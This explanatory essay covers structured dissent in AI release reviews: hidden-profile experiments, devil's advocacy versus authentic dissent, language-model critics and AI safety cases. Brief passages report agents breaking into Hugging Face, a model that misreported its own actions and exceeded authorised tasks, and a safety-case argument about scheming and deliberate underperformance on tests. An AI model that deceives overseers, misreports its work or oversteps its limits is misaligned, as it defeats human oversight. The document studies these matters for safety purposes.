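# Red-team markets and structured dissent in judging whether an AI system is safe

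## Why a review can miss doubts that some reviewers hold

A safety decision is a choice by a developer or regulator to train, use, release, restrict or withhold an AI system. Most such decisions rest on a review in which several people read test results and incident reports, discuss them, and advise whoever makes the decision. Some reviewers may doubt that the system is safe without affecting the outcome, because they keep quiet or the others do not follow up on their concerns.

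Structured dissent is any procedure that requires or pays someone to state the case against the group's leading view. A company can assign a critic, commission a written case against release, collect private estimates before anyone speaks, or ask two people who disagree to design a test together. It can also offer money, through a reward for demonstrating a failure or a betting market on whether one will occur. A "red team" is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. "Red-team market" has no settled meaning, but here it means any betting market in which people can profit by correctly predicting that a system will fail. The baseline for judging all of these is unstructured review, in which people read and discuss the evidence with no assigned roles, private estimates or required replies.

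### Who decides, and on what evidence

Senior executives at an AI company usually make the final decision on a release, with advice from staff. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. Companies differ in how they pass objections up this chain.

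Reviewers have a lot of evidence to read. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, mentions offline tests and a programme in which internal and external testers try to talk the model out of its safeguards. It also describes monitoring of the full record of what the model does, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation of alignment (the degree to which a model does what people want) that can block internal use. No single reviewer is likely to read all of this, so people divide the reading or rely on summaries.

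Some safety decisions come long before a release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it raised its security standards for the training environment, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

A month later, on 28 September, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. But according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, it was also better than earlier models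 at finishing demanding work without help, and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets obstacles.

In that case the bad news came from the company's own tests and reached the decision-makers. A doubt is easier to miss when it rests on a few logs or on one engineer's reading of them.

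### Talk about what everyone already knows

Four things in particular can keep a doubt out of a decision: discussion that stays on what everyone already knows, conformity, deference to rank, and the personal consequences of delaying a release. Psychologists have studied the first most closely, using a task called a hidden profile. Each member's own facts point away from the best option, and the group can identify it only by combining what its members know.

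Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to read about three invented candidates for student body president and then to choose the best one in groups of four. Each candidate had 16 attributes, and Candidate A had twice as many good ones as B or C. In 18 groups every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only part, though the four together still held every fact. One version of the divided task tilted everybody towards B:

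| Candidate | Held by the group as a whole (good / neutral / bad) | Read by each member (good / neutral / bad) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

The groups then talked freely, with no roles and no required replies, which makes them a fair model of unstructured review. Members had been told that others in their group might hold different facts. Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. In the version shown above, individual support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Members remembered more good points about the winner after the discussion, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no reliably larger share of the points against it.

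Stasser and Titus also ran a version in which half of each group leaned towards B and half towards C, because they expected the disagreement to bring out more facts. It did not, and these groups chose A no more often than groups that began in broad agreement. Seven groups chose A when the facts were divided among their members, and all seven had started, by chance, with at least two members who already preferred A.

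Later work supports the basic finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies. As summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), it found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed ones. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives the correlations with decision quality, which were 0.56 for how much of the unshared information came out and only 0.25 for how far the conversation concentrated on it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups tried to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. Members talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information discussed affected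 the quality of the choice. Some groups do succeed, and the failure rate varies with the task. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups got the right answer.

The cause is less settled. Stasser and Titus proposed a sampling account, in which a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact independently mentions it with probability *p*, then a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a group of twelve with *p* = 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up about 99% of the time, and a fact that two people know comes up 51% of the time. *Process gains in group decision making* attributes more of the problem to groups exchanging too little information of any kind. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points to repetition, since an argument gains weight each time someone restates it, even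 if the restatement adds nothing new.

People may also discount new facts that go against the preference they arrived with. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and co-workers that, for this reason, almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact. If so, circulating the worrying logs to all reviewers would solve only part of the problem.

### Conformity, and the argument over groupthink

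When people learn what others prefer, they can pay less attention to the information those others hold. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, some participants received made-up reports of their fellow members' preferences before working on a hidden profile. They solved it 28% of the time, against 61% for participants who received no such reports. The order of discussion had a similar effect in face-to-face groups: 7% of groups that began by announcing preferences found the best option, against 40% of groups that exchanged facts first. A review that begins by asking each reviewer for a verdict uses the less successful order.

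The best-known theory is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis set out in 1972. Janis argued that close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives, especially when they are under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who has declared a preference. His evidence came mainly from case studies of American foreign policy, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961.

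Critics have attacked both Janis's evidence and his account of the causes. He chose episodes whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find faulty deliberation behind a fiasco. Laboratory tests have given weak and inconsistent support to his central claim that cohesion among members does the harm, as Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued at length in a 1993 review. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the theory is too narrow, because self-censorship and false consensus turn up in ordinary groups that meet few of Janis's conditions. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that groups suppress dissent, but they disagree about when and why. Some evidence points to group norms. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir found that groups with a norm of critical thought did better on a hidden-profile task than groups with a norm of consensus. On that evidence, a company has little reason to worry that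 its reviewers like one another, and more reason to ask whether the group expects them to be critical.

### Rank and the cost of delay

The students in these experiments were equals with nothing at stake, so their behaviour cannot show how rank affects dissent. The usual example of that effect is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. This is a single case remembered for its ending, so it has the same weakness as Janis's. But it does show that a clear, timely objection from experts can still fail once senior people have made their wishes plain. When a senior person speaks early, later statements also become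 less informative, because eleven people who agree with a vice-president have not given eleven independent opinions.

Reviewers also have an incentive not to cause delays. In August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies could end up on different release timetables just as both were preparing for expected stock-market listings. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, where the company has launched products before. Colleagues can easily see and identify the harm a reviewer does by causing a delay in such a week. If the reviewer was right, the harm that the delay prevented never happens, so there is little evidence afterwards that the delay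 was useful. A reviewer who stays silent and turns out to have been wrong shares the blame with everyone else involved. This is an argument from incentives, and none of the experiments above measures how strong the effect is.

### Twelve reviewers

In an invented example that later sections return to, twelve reviewers each judge the chance that a new model will cause a serious incident within 90 days of release. Ten say 2%. The other two, who have read logs that the ten have not, say 30%.

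The company wants one number. The median, the middle value when the estimates stand in order, is 2%, exactly what it would be if the two had agreed with everyone else. The mean is

(10 × 2% + 2 × 30%) / 12 = 80% / 12 ≈ 6.7%.

Suppose the company withholds any model whose estimated risk exceeds 5%. Given the same estimates from the same reviewers, it would release the model if it used the median and withhold it if it used the mean. The method of combining estimates therefore determines how much the minority counts. There are many such pooling formulas, and a company that has never deliberately chosen one still uses one, often something close to a majority vote.

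No formula for combining the reviewers' estimates can add the evidence in the logs. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person therefore leans towards guilty, and every way of counting their votes gives guilty, even though the full evidence contains three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Likewise, if the ten reviewers who have not read the logs did so, they might move most of the way to 30%, or they might recognise a harmless fault in the test set-up and bring the other two down to 2%. No reviewer believes the combined figure of 6.7%, and the evidence may not support it either.

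### What "improves the decision" can mean

A procedure for dissent might improve on unstructured review by bringing more relevant facts into the discussion, such as the contents of those logs. It might produce probability estimates that are more accurate over many cases. It might also stop more unsafe systems or block fewer safe ones. Studies often measure only one of these effects.

A group can reach the right decision more often without sharing much more of what its members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 online groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task, in which each member holds some facts the others lack. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. Unaided groups succeeded 32.6% of the time and assisted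 groups 56.5%. When the model wrote to each member privately, the success rate rose just as much, but groups revealed hardly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did (1.9 on average against 1.7, not a significant difference). A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, and assistance also made unanimous votes more likely. Part of the gain may therefore reflect readier agreement, which is a poor aim for a safety review.

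Review rules trade off stopping unsafe systems against letting safe ones through. If a company let any reviewer who saw more than a 10% chance of danger veto a release, it would catch more dangerous models but also hold up more harmless ones. Improving on both requires better information or better use of it.

The outcome of a single release does not settle who was right either. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that it is hard to assess a decision on what people knew at the time, because observers lean too heavily on how things turned out. In the example, an incident within 90 days would be strong evidence for the minority, because it is 15 times as likely if the two reviewers are right as if the ten are (30% against 2%). Ninety days without an incident would be much weaker evidence for the majority, because that is only 1.4 times as likely if the ten are right as if the two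 are (98% against 70%). If the company withholds the model, nobody will learn what 90 days of public use of GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought. Wrongly blocked systems are therefore the hardest of the four to count outside a laboratory.

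## Assigned critics and real dissenters: procedures and experiments

The Catholic Church ran the best-known office for structured dissent. From 1587, a church lawyer called the Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate (*advocatus diaboli*), argued against each candidate for sainthood. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and in the evidence, and might argue that the reported miracles were frauds. A "God's advocate" argued in favour. Pope John Paul II cut back the office in 1983, when he streamlined the canonization process.

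The Church can still hear critics, as it did when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood and took testimony from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that the Church listened to Hitchens and decided his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens believed what he said, whereas a Promoter of the Faith argued against a candidate because it was his job. Psychologists have tested whether that difference changes how a group thinks and what it decides.

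### How devil's advocacy works

In a meeting, "let me play devil's advocate" often introduces a single remark that everyone then forgets. The formal procedure requires written work and a reply. Experimenters in the 1980s used versions close to the following one, adapted here to a release review:

1. Part of the group writes a recommendation, such as releasing the model to all paying users, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind it.
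2. The chair assigns one person or a small team to argue against the recommendation, whatever they privately believe.
3. The critics receive the whole written case. In a release review they also need the test results and logs beneath it, since a summary may leave out what they are looking for.
4. They produce a critique that sets out the weak assumptions, the gaps in the evidence and the reasons not to go ahead. They do not have to propose anything else.
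5. The people who wrote the recommendation answer each point, either by changing the recommendation or by defending it with evidence.
6. The exchange repeats until both sides accept a version or the chair stops it. The group then writes down its final recommendation, its assumptions and any objection that it has not resolved.

Suppose the ten unworried reviewers in the earlier example write the recommendation, assuming that the alarming logs came from a fault in the test set-up. A critic who has those logs can ask for evidence of a fault, and the reviewers then have to find some or revise their estimate.

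### How dialectical inquiry works

Dialectical inquiry asks the opponents for a complete plan of their own. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed it for business strategy, drawing on the philosopher C. West Churchman. Its steps are:

1. One subgroup writes a plan and the assumptions on which it depends.
2. A second subgroup receives both and writes a credible opposite for each important assumption.
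3. The second subgroup builds a full rival plan on those opposites, using the same body of evidence.
4. Each side presents its plan, and the two debate which assumptions hold up.
5. The whole group lists the assumptions that it now accepts and writes a plan that fits them. This may be neither of the originals.

In the example, the opposing assumption would be that the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the logs. A plan based on that assumption might be to release the model to a few hundred business customers, with no access to outside tools, for the first 90 days. Cosier, whose experiments helped to start the comparison between the two methods, thought the basic difference was that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action and devil's advocacy does not. He thought a critique alone might bring most of the benefit.

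Mason and Mitroff also developed a fuller version called strategic assumption surfacing and testing. Separate groups, chosen to differ, first state what would have to be true for their preferred strategy to succeed. They rate each assumption by how much the strategy depends on it and how sure they are of it, so that debate can focus on those that are both important and doubtful. After the debate, the groups negotiate a common set of assumptions and build a combined strategy from it. The rating step may be the most useful part for a safety review, because a case for release can rest on dozens of assumptions, most of which will be either safe to make or unimportant.

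### Comparisons with consensus discussion

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus discussion. Groups of MBA students each used one of the three methods to analyse a business case. The consensus groups talked until they reached a solution that every member could accept, which is fairly close to unstructured review. Raters then scored the quality of each group's recommendations and of the assumptions it had identified.

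Groups using either conflict method scored higher than consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working with the same people and more ready to accept the group's decision. The lower acceptance in the conflict groups could matter after a release decision, because engineers who do not accept a restriction may put little effort into enforcing it.

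A business case has no correct answer to check against, so this experiment measured quality by raters' opinions of a written product. A group that has just been through a critique will probably write a more careful document, and raters may score it higher for that care even if the underlying choice is no better.

Three years later, two of the same researchers, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), asked where the advantage came from. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* compared each group's work with the average work of its members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. On this evidence, free discussion added little to what members could have done alone. Beating the average member is a modest standard, though, because a group can do it by adopting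 its best member's work.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who were not. Much of this research used the "expert approach" rather than free discussion as its baseline. In the expert approach, a decision-maker receives an analysis and a proposal from staff experts with no organised opposition. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise describe past work as showing that both methods improve on such approaches. The finding therefore applies most directly to an executive who reads a safety team's recommendation with a critique attached, and is weaker evidence about twelve reviewers talking to one another.

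Some of those early experiments also bore little resemblance to a meeting. In a common design, participants predicted a number from several cues, saw the right answer, and gradually learned how much weight each cue deserved. The "devil's advocate" could be just a document. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) describes an experiment that delivered its treatments either in writing or on videotape. Schweiger and Finger (1984) reported signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier researchers had applied either method properly.

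Experiments have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though it took longer. The 1986 result on assumptions was the opposite. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business simulation, one with final-year students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it, so conflict does not always cause the dissatisfaction found in 1986.

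The case for using some organised conflict is stronger than the case for either form of it. But each method also has the group write down its assumptions, divide the work and discuss the problem twice, and any of these might help without a critic. Researchers who study real disagreement have raised this objection to the whole literature on assigned dissent, because an experiment that compares a structured debate with a loose conversation cannot show which part of the procedure helped.

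### Critics who play a part

People may discount a critic they know is playing a part. If the chair has told Maria to attack the plan, her colleagues can treat each objection as part of the exercise. They cannot change her mind, because they do not know what she thinks, and they do not need to wonder why a sensible colleague disagrees with them.

Nemeth began testing this at Berkeley in 1998. Four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated by computer about compensation in a personal injury case. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000", and every participant started below $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the others were scripted. In one condition, everybody agreed. In another, one member argued for a high award out of apparent conviction. In a third, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked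 for a devil's advocate.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held. Using a devil's advocate in a release review could therefore make reviewers better at defending the plan.

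The obvious repair is to choose a critic who believes the criticism and to let everybody know it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested that repair. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenter typing the same dissenting script each time. Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health gives the conditions:

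- an authentic dissenter, whom nobody had asked to argue
- a devil's advocate whose own opinion the group did not know
- a devil's advocate who the group knew disagreed with the script
- a devil's advocate who the group knew agreed with the script

Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had met the authentic dissenter listed more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates had a significant effect, whatever the group knew about the advocate's beliefs. Even when the advocate made the same arguments as the authentic dissenter and the group knew that the advocate believed them, the experimenter's request to play devil's advocate was enough to remove the benefit.

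This is good evidence that the role itself weakens a critic, but not that it leads to worse decisions. An injury award has no correct amount, and a longer list of ideas for a management problem may not contain the one that works. Generating more ideas has some value in a safety review, because it can reveal more ways a system could fail, but the review's main purpose is to get the release decision right.

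Experienced staff show a similar pattern in the information they look for. In an experiment reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members privately favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. The researchers also varied whether a group used devil's advocacy, so they could examine real and contrived dissent separately and together.

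The experiment measured how strongly groups preferred information that supported their favourite option when they looked for more. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence explained part of the effect. Groups whose members agree from the start tend to be confident, and an assigned critic may not reduce that confidence enough. A balanced search ought to help a group find problems with a model, but the experiment again measured only a step in the process and did not score whether the groups chose well.

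### Real disagreement and correct decisions

The most informative experiment on correctness uses a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool their facts to find the best option. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the other three candidates had four good and six bad. But each member saw only some of these attributes, three good and three bad for C and four good and two bad for each of the others, so C looked worse than the others.

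The researchers asked everyone for a private preference first and then built the groups from the answers. They could therefore create disagreement directly, and could separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of having somebody in the room who was right. They analysed 135 groups:

| Members before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
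| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Held all the facts from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement raised the success rate by 19 percentage points even when nobody began with the right answer. Having one person who preferred C, the right answer, raised it by another 36 points. That person had no more information than the others and started without an ally, so a simple vote would have gone against C or tied. Whether the group split two against one or three ways made no difference to the success rate.

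The videotapes of the discussions suggest why. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one of the agreeing groups, the members named their favourites, found that they matched and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. How much a group said about C mattered most. Groups brought up 46% of the facts about C when their members agreed, 58% when their members favoured different wrong candidates, and 77% when at least one member supported C. Once the researchers took this into account, disagreement no longer had a significant effect of its own.

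These results also help explain why Stasser and Titus found no benefit in dividing their groups between two candidates. They tried to create disagreement only through the facts they handed out, and many groups may never have disagreed as intended. By a later count that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite, at most 15 of 57 groups had the pattern of preferences that the facts should have created.

The benefit of having a supporter of C is large and clear, but the benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is only just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.044). It would not have been significant if one more of the 28 agreeing groups had found the right pilot. The people who preferred C after reading an even-handed set of facts were also not randomly selected. They may have been more careful readers or more stubborn arguers, which may account for some of the 62%.

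The task was easier than a release review in one respect, because the experimenters told every group that one candidate was clearly the best given all the facts and that it had to find out which. Reviewers of an AI system get no such assurance. A company that told reviewers "there is a serious problem in these logs, find it" would get a different review from one that asked whether anybody had concerns.

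Training people to share information does not seem to fully replace disagreement. Klocke (2007) found that training led groups to share more information but did not improve their decisions. Real disagreement did improve decisions in untrained groups.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for dissent is less favourable. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of conflict in teams and found that disagreement about the task was associated, on average, with worse performance and lower satisfaction. Teams that are already failing may argue more, so the correlation does not show that arguing harmed them. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about provoking disagreement in a group that has to work together for years, unlike the students choosing a pilot. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues themselves list longer discussions, weaker cohesion and members withdrawing from the task among the likely drawbacks.

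None of these experiments tests whether groups reach the right answer more often with an authentic dissenter than with an assigned critic. The Nemeth experiments had no right answer, and the pilot experiment didn't include an assigned critic. The claim that real dissenters lead to more correct decisions than devil's advocates is therefore an inference from two sets of results. This inference is reasonable because an authentic dissenter usually knows or has noticed something, while an assigned critic may have only what the majority has read.

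### When nobody dares to object

Defenders of devil's advocacy can reply that these comparisons assume a real dissenter will speak up. If a vice-president has already praised the launch, people with doubts may stay silent unless a critic is assigned. Someone whose job is to object can raise a doubt without seeming disloyal, and a reviewer who privately shares that doubt can then support it at less risk.

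The comparisons with consensus discussion support this reply, since groups with an assigned critic or a rival plan produced better-rated work than groups with neither. The early conformity experiments that Nemeth mentions in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* also support it. In those experiments, a majority had power because it was unanimous, and one challenger could free other people to speak even when the challenger was wrong. But the challengers seemed to mean what they said, so it is uncertain how much of this effect a known role-player would have.

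*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports a later experiment that combined real and assigned dissent in the same groups. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options, and the researchers studied their tendency to keep putting money into a losing one. The tendency fell in groups that had real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. The role may have worked by giving an existing disagreement a protected place in the discussion. Greitemeyer and colleagues left it open whether the groups that held back were more rational, because persisting with a losing option is sometimes correct.

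If the role mainly makes it safer for people to voice doubts they already have, it will help most in groups with hidden dissenters and least in groups where everyone sincerely agrees. An assigned critic can still help a group that agrees, but only by finding something new. In the running example, two of the twelve reviewers have read the worrying logs, so a chair who picks a critic at random has a one-in-six chance of picking one of them. If the chair picks anyone else, the critique will probably consist of general doubts that the majority has already considered. Giving the critic the logs would help more than telling them to argue fiercely.

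Preparation can also narrow the gap between assigned critics and real dissenters. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that someone who spends days writing out the opposing case comes close to real dissent. This is her judgment, not an experimental result, but it fits the rest of the evidence, because someone who works on a case that long may find facts the group lacks and come to believe part of the case.

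### Language models as the critic

A language model can write objections in seconds, and no employee has to put their name to them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a language model as the critic in groups that made decisions with recommendations from a separate AI system. They varied whether the critic challenged that system's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and whether it replied to what members wrote.

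Having the critic challenge the AI system's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Members usually reported that the critic added little to their workload, and they gave higher ratings to versions of the critic that replied to them. This matters for companies that already use models to summarise test results, because reviewers can defer to such a summary as they can to a senior colleague.

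*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied dissent in groups with unequal rank. The 48 participants worked in groups of four, with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. A model argued against the direction the group was taking. One junior member said afterwards that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", which is the kind of protection for dissenters that defenders of assigned critics hope for. But junior members described the effect on the outcome as subtle, and one saw no point in the extra mental effort if the group was going to decide the same thing anyway. The paper also hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions, while constant challenge tires people and makes the discussion unpleasant.

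A model can also relay a real person's objection. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that puts a minority's view to the group in the model's words, so that the person who holds it need not come forward. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) treats this kind of mediation and the model's own counterarguments as two separate ways to support a dissenter. The distinction matches the one between authentic and assigned dissent, because a mediated objection starts from something a reviewer believes. In a safety review, that belief may rest on logs that only this reviewer has read. Mediation may preserve the content of the objection but make it less persuasive, because colleagues cannot see the dissenter's conviction or question the dissenter directly, and on Nemeth's account those are what make people reconsider.

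The best evidence on correctness comes from the online hiring groups described earlier, which chose the right candidate more often with a language model's help. In the instructions that Córdova and colleagues published, the model had to play devil's advocate by identifying the candidate the group currently favoured, choosing a rival, and giving strong reasons for that rival in no more than 75 words. In private messages, it drew on the facts the recipient held. The instructions barred it from inventing facts, judging which were more important, or revealing which were private.

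This is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy in Cosier's terms, because the model had to name an alternative. It also resembles the successful approach in the pilot experiment, where success depended on how much a group said about the option it was neglecting. However, the gain cannot be attributed to the challenges alone, because the model also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members.

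In a release review, the model acting as critic may come from the same developer as the model under review. The two could share training data and weaknesses, so the critic may miss failures that the other model also tends to miss or misreport. None of the experiments above tested this. A company can reduce the risk by using another developer's model, if its security rules allow that, and by having a person check each objection against the logs.

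### Rules for a release review

Most of this evidence comes from students and invented tasks, so a company should treat the following rules as sensible defaults and check whether they help.

1. *Put someone who already disagrees on the panel.* One person with the right preference made the largest difference in the pilot experiment. A company that draws three panel members at random from the twelve reviewers will leave out both worried ones 55% of the time (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10). It needs to ask all twelve privately first.

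2. *Ask people for the objections they hold, without giving them a role.* In Nemeth, Brown and Rogers's experiment, a critic who believed every word lost the benefit of dissent once the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. "What worries you about this model?" is a better request than "Please argue against the release."

3. *If nobody objects, assign a critic and give that person the logs and several days.* Groups with assigned critics produced better-rated work than consensus groups, so the role is worth having when the alternative is no dissent at all. The time and the logs give the critic a chance to find something that the others have not seen.

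4. *Make the group go through the evidence for the option it is neglecting.* If most reviewers favour release, the chair can ask each of them for every fact that supports delay before anyone argues about a verdict. Discussion of the neglected candidate accounted for the benefit of disagreement in the pilot experiment, and groups that exchanged facts before preferences did better in the work described earlier.

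5. *Ask for a rival plan when a realistic one exists.* The experiments do not show that dialectical inquiry is generally better than devil's advocacy, so the choice can depend on the decision. If the company could limit the release to certain customers or switch off some tools, someone should work that plan out in full. If it can only release or withhold, a critique is quicker to write.

6. *Do not judge the procedure by how much reviewers enjoy it.* The consensus groups of 1986 were the most satisfied and produced the weakest work. Their members also accepted the decision more readily, so a company that uses a conflict method should explain to the people who must carry out the decision how it answered their objections.

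7. *Let a language model suggest objections, but do not count it as a dissenter.* Private prompts to each reviewer cost little, and assisted groups chose correctly more often in the hiring experiment. If the model's objections are the only ones on record, the company still does not know whether any of its reviewers has doubts.

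## Written cases against safety and outside review of AI safety cases

A critic with several days and access to the logs can write out a full objection. People outside the company can do the same if the developer first sets out its own reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk case, or counter-case, is the opposing argument, also based on evidence, that the system is not safe enough for that use.

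### How a safety case is built

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, note that six British industries already use safety cases, and propose a version for AI. The developer would work through six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including the models, other software and people involved, and the setting in which it will run.
2. Replace the vague claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers.
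3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse.
5. Argue that each part, acting alone, is unlikely enough to cause one of those outcomes.
6. Argue the same for the parts acting together.

In the last two steps the developer can argue that the system is incapable of the harm, that controls such as monitoring would prevent it, or that the system behaves reliably enough to be trusted. For very advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument, which relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust.

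The finished case looks like a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A critic can therefore challenge one step at a time. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, invalidates a step. In the example of the twelve reviewers, the ten who favour release rely on the claim that a faulty test set-up produced the alarming logs. "The behaviour continued after engineers repaired the set-up" would be a defeater. It is more useful than general unease because everyone can see which claim it threatens and what evidence would resolve it.

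Researchers at Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in 2025. They argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers do not want. Their argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
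- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The second premise has a safety margin, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But the first premise has no such margin. If the reader is 80% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument supports its conclusion with only about 79% confidence (0.8 × 0.99), and better tests could raise that to at most 80%. The two judgments also may not be independent, since a model that deliberately did badly on tests could make both wrong.

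### Why authors tend to confirm their own case

A company usually writes a safety case for a system it has already built and hopes to use. Its writers look for evidence that supports the main claim, and their employer benefits if they find it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised the usual procedure, in which a developer proposes a case and an evaluator assesses it. According to Clymer and colleagues, she argues that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice what is missing.

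The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how the system might fail. Like Challenger, this is only one accident, so it cannot show how often safety cases miss a fatal fault.

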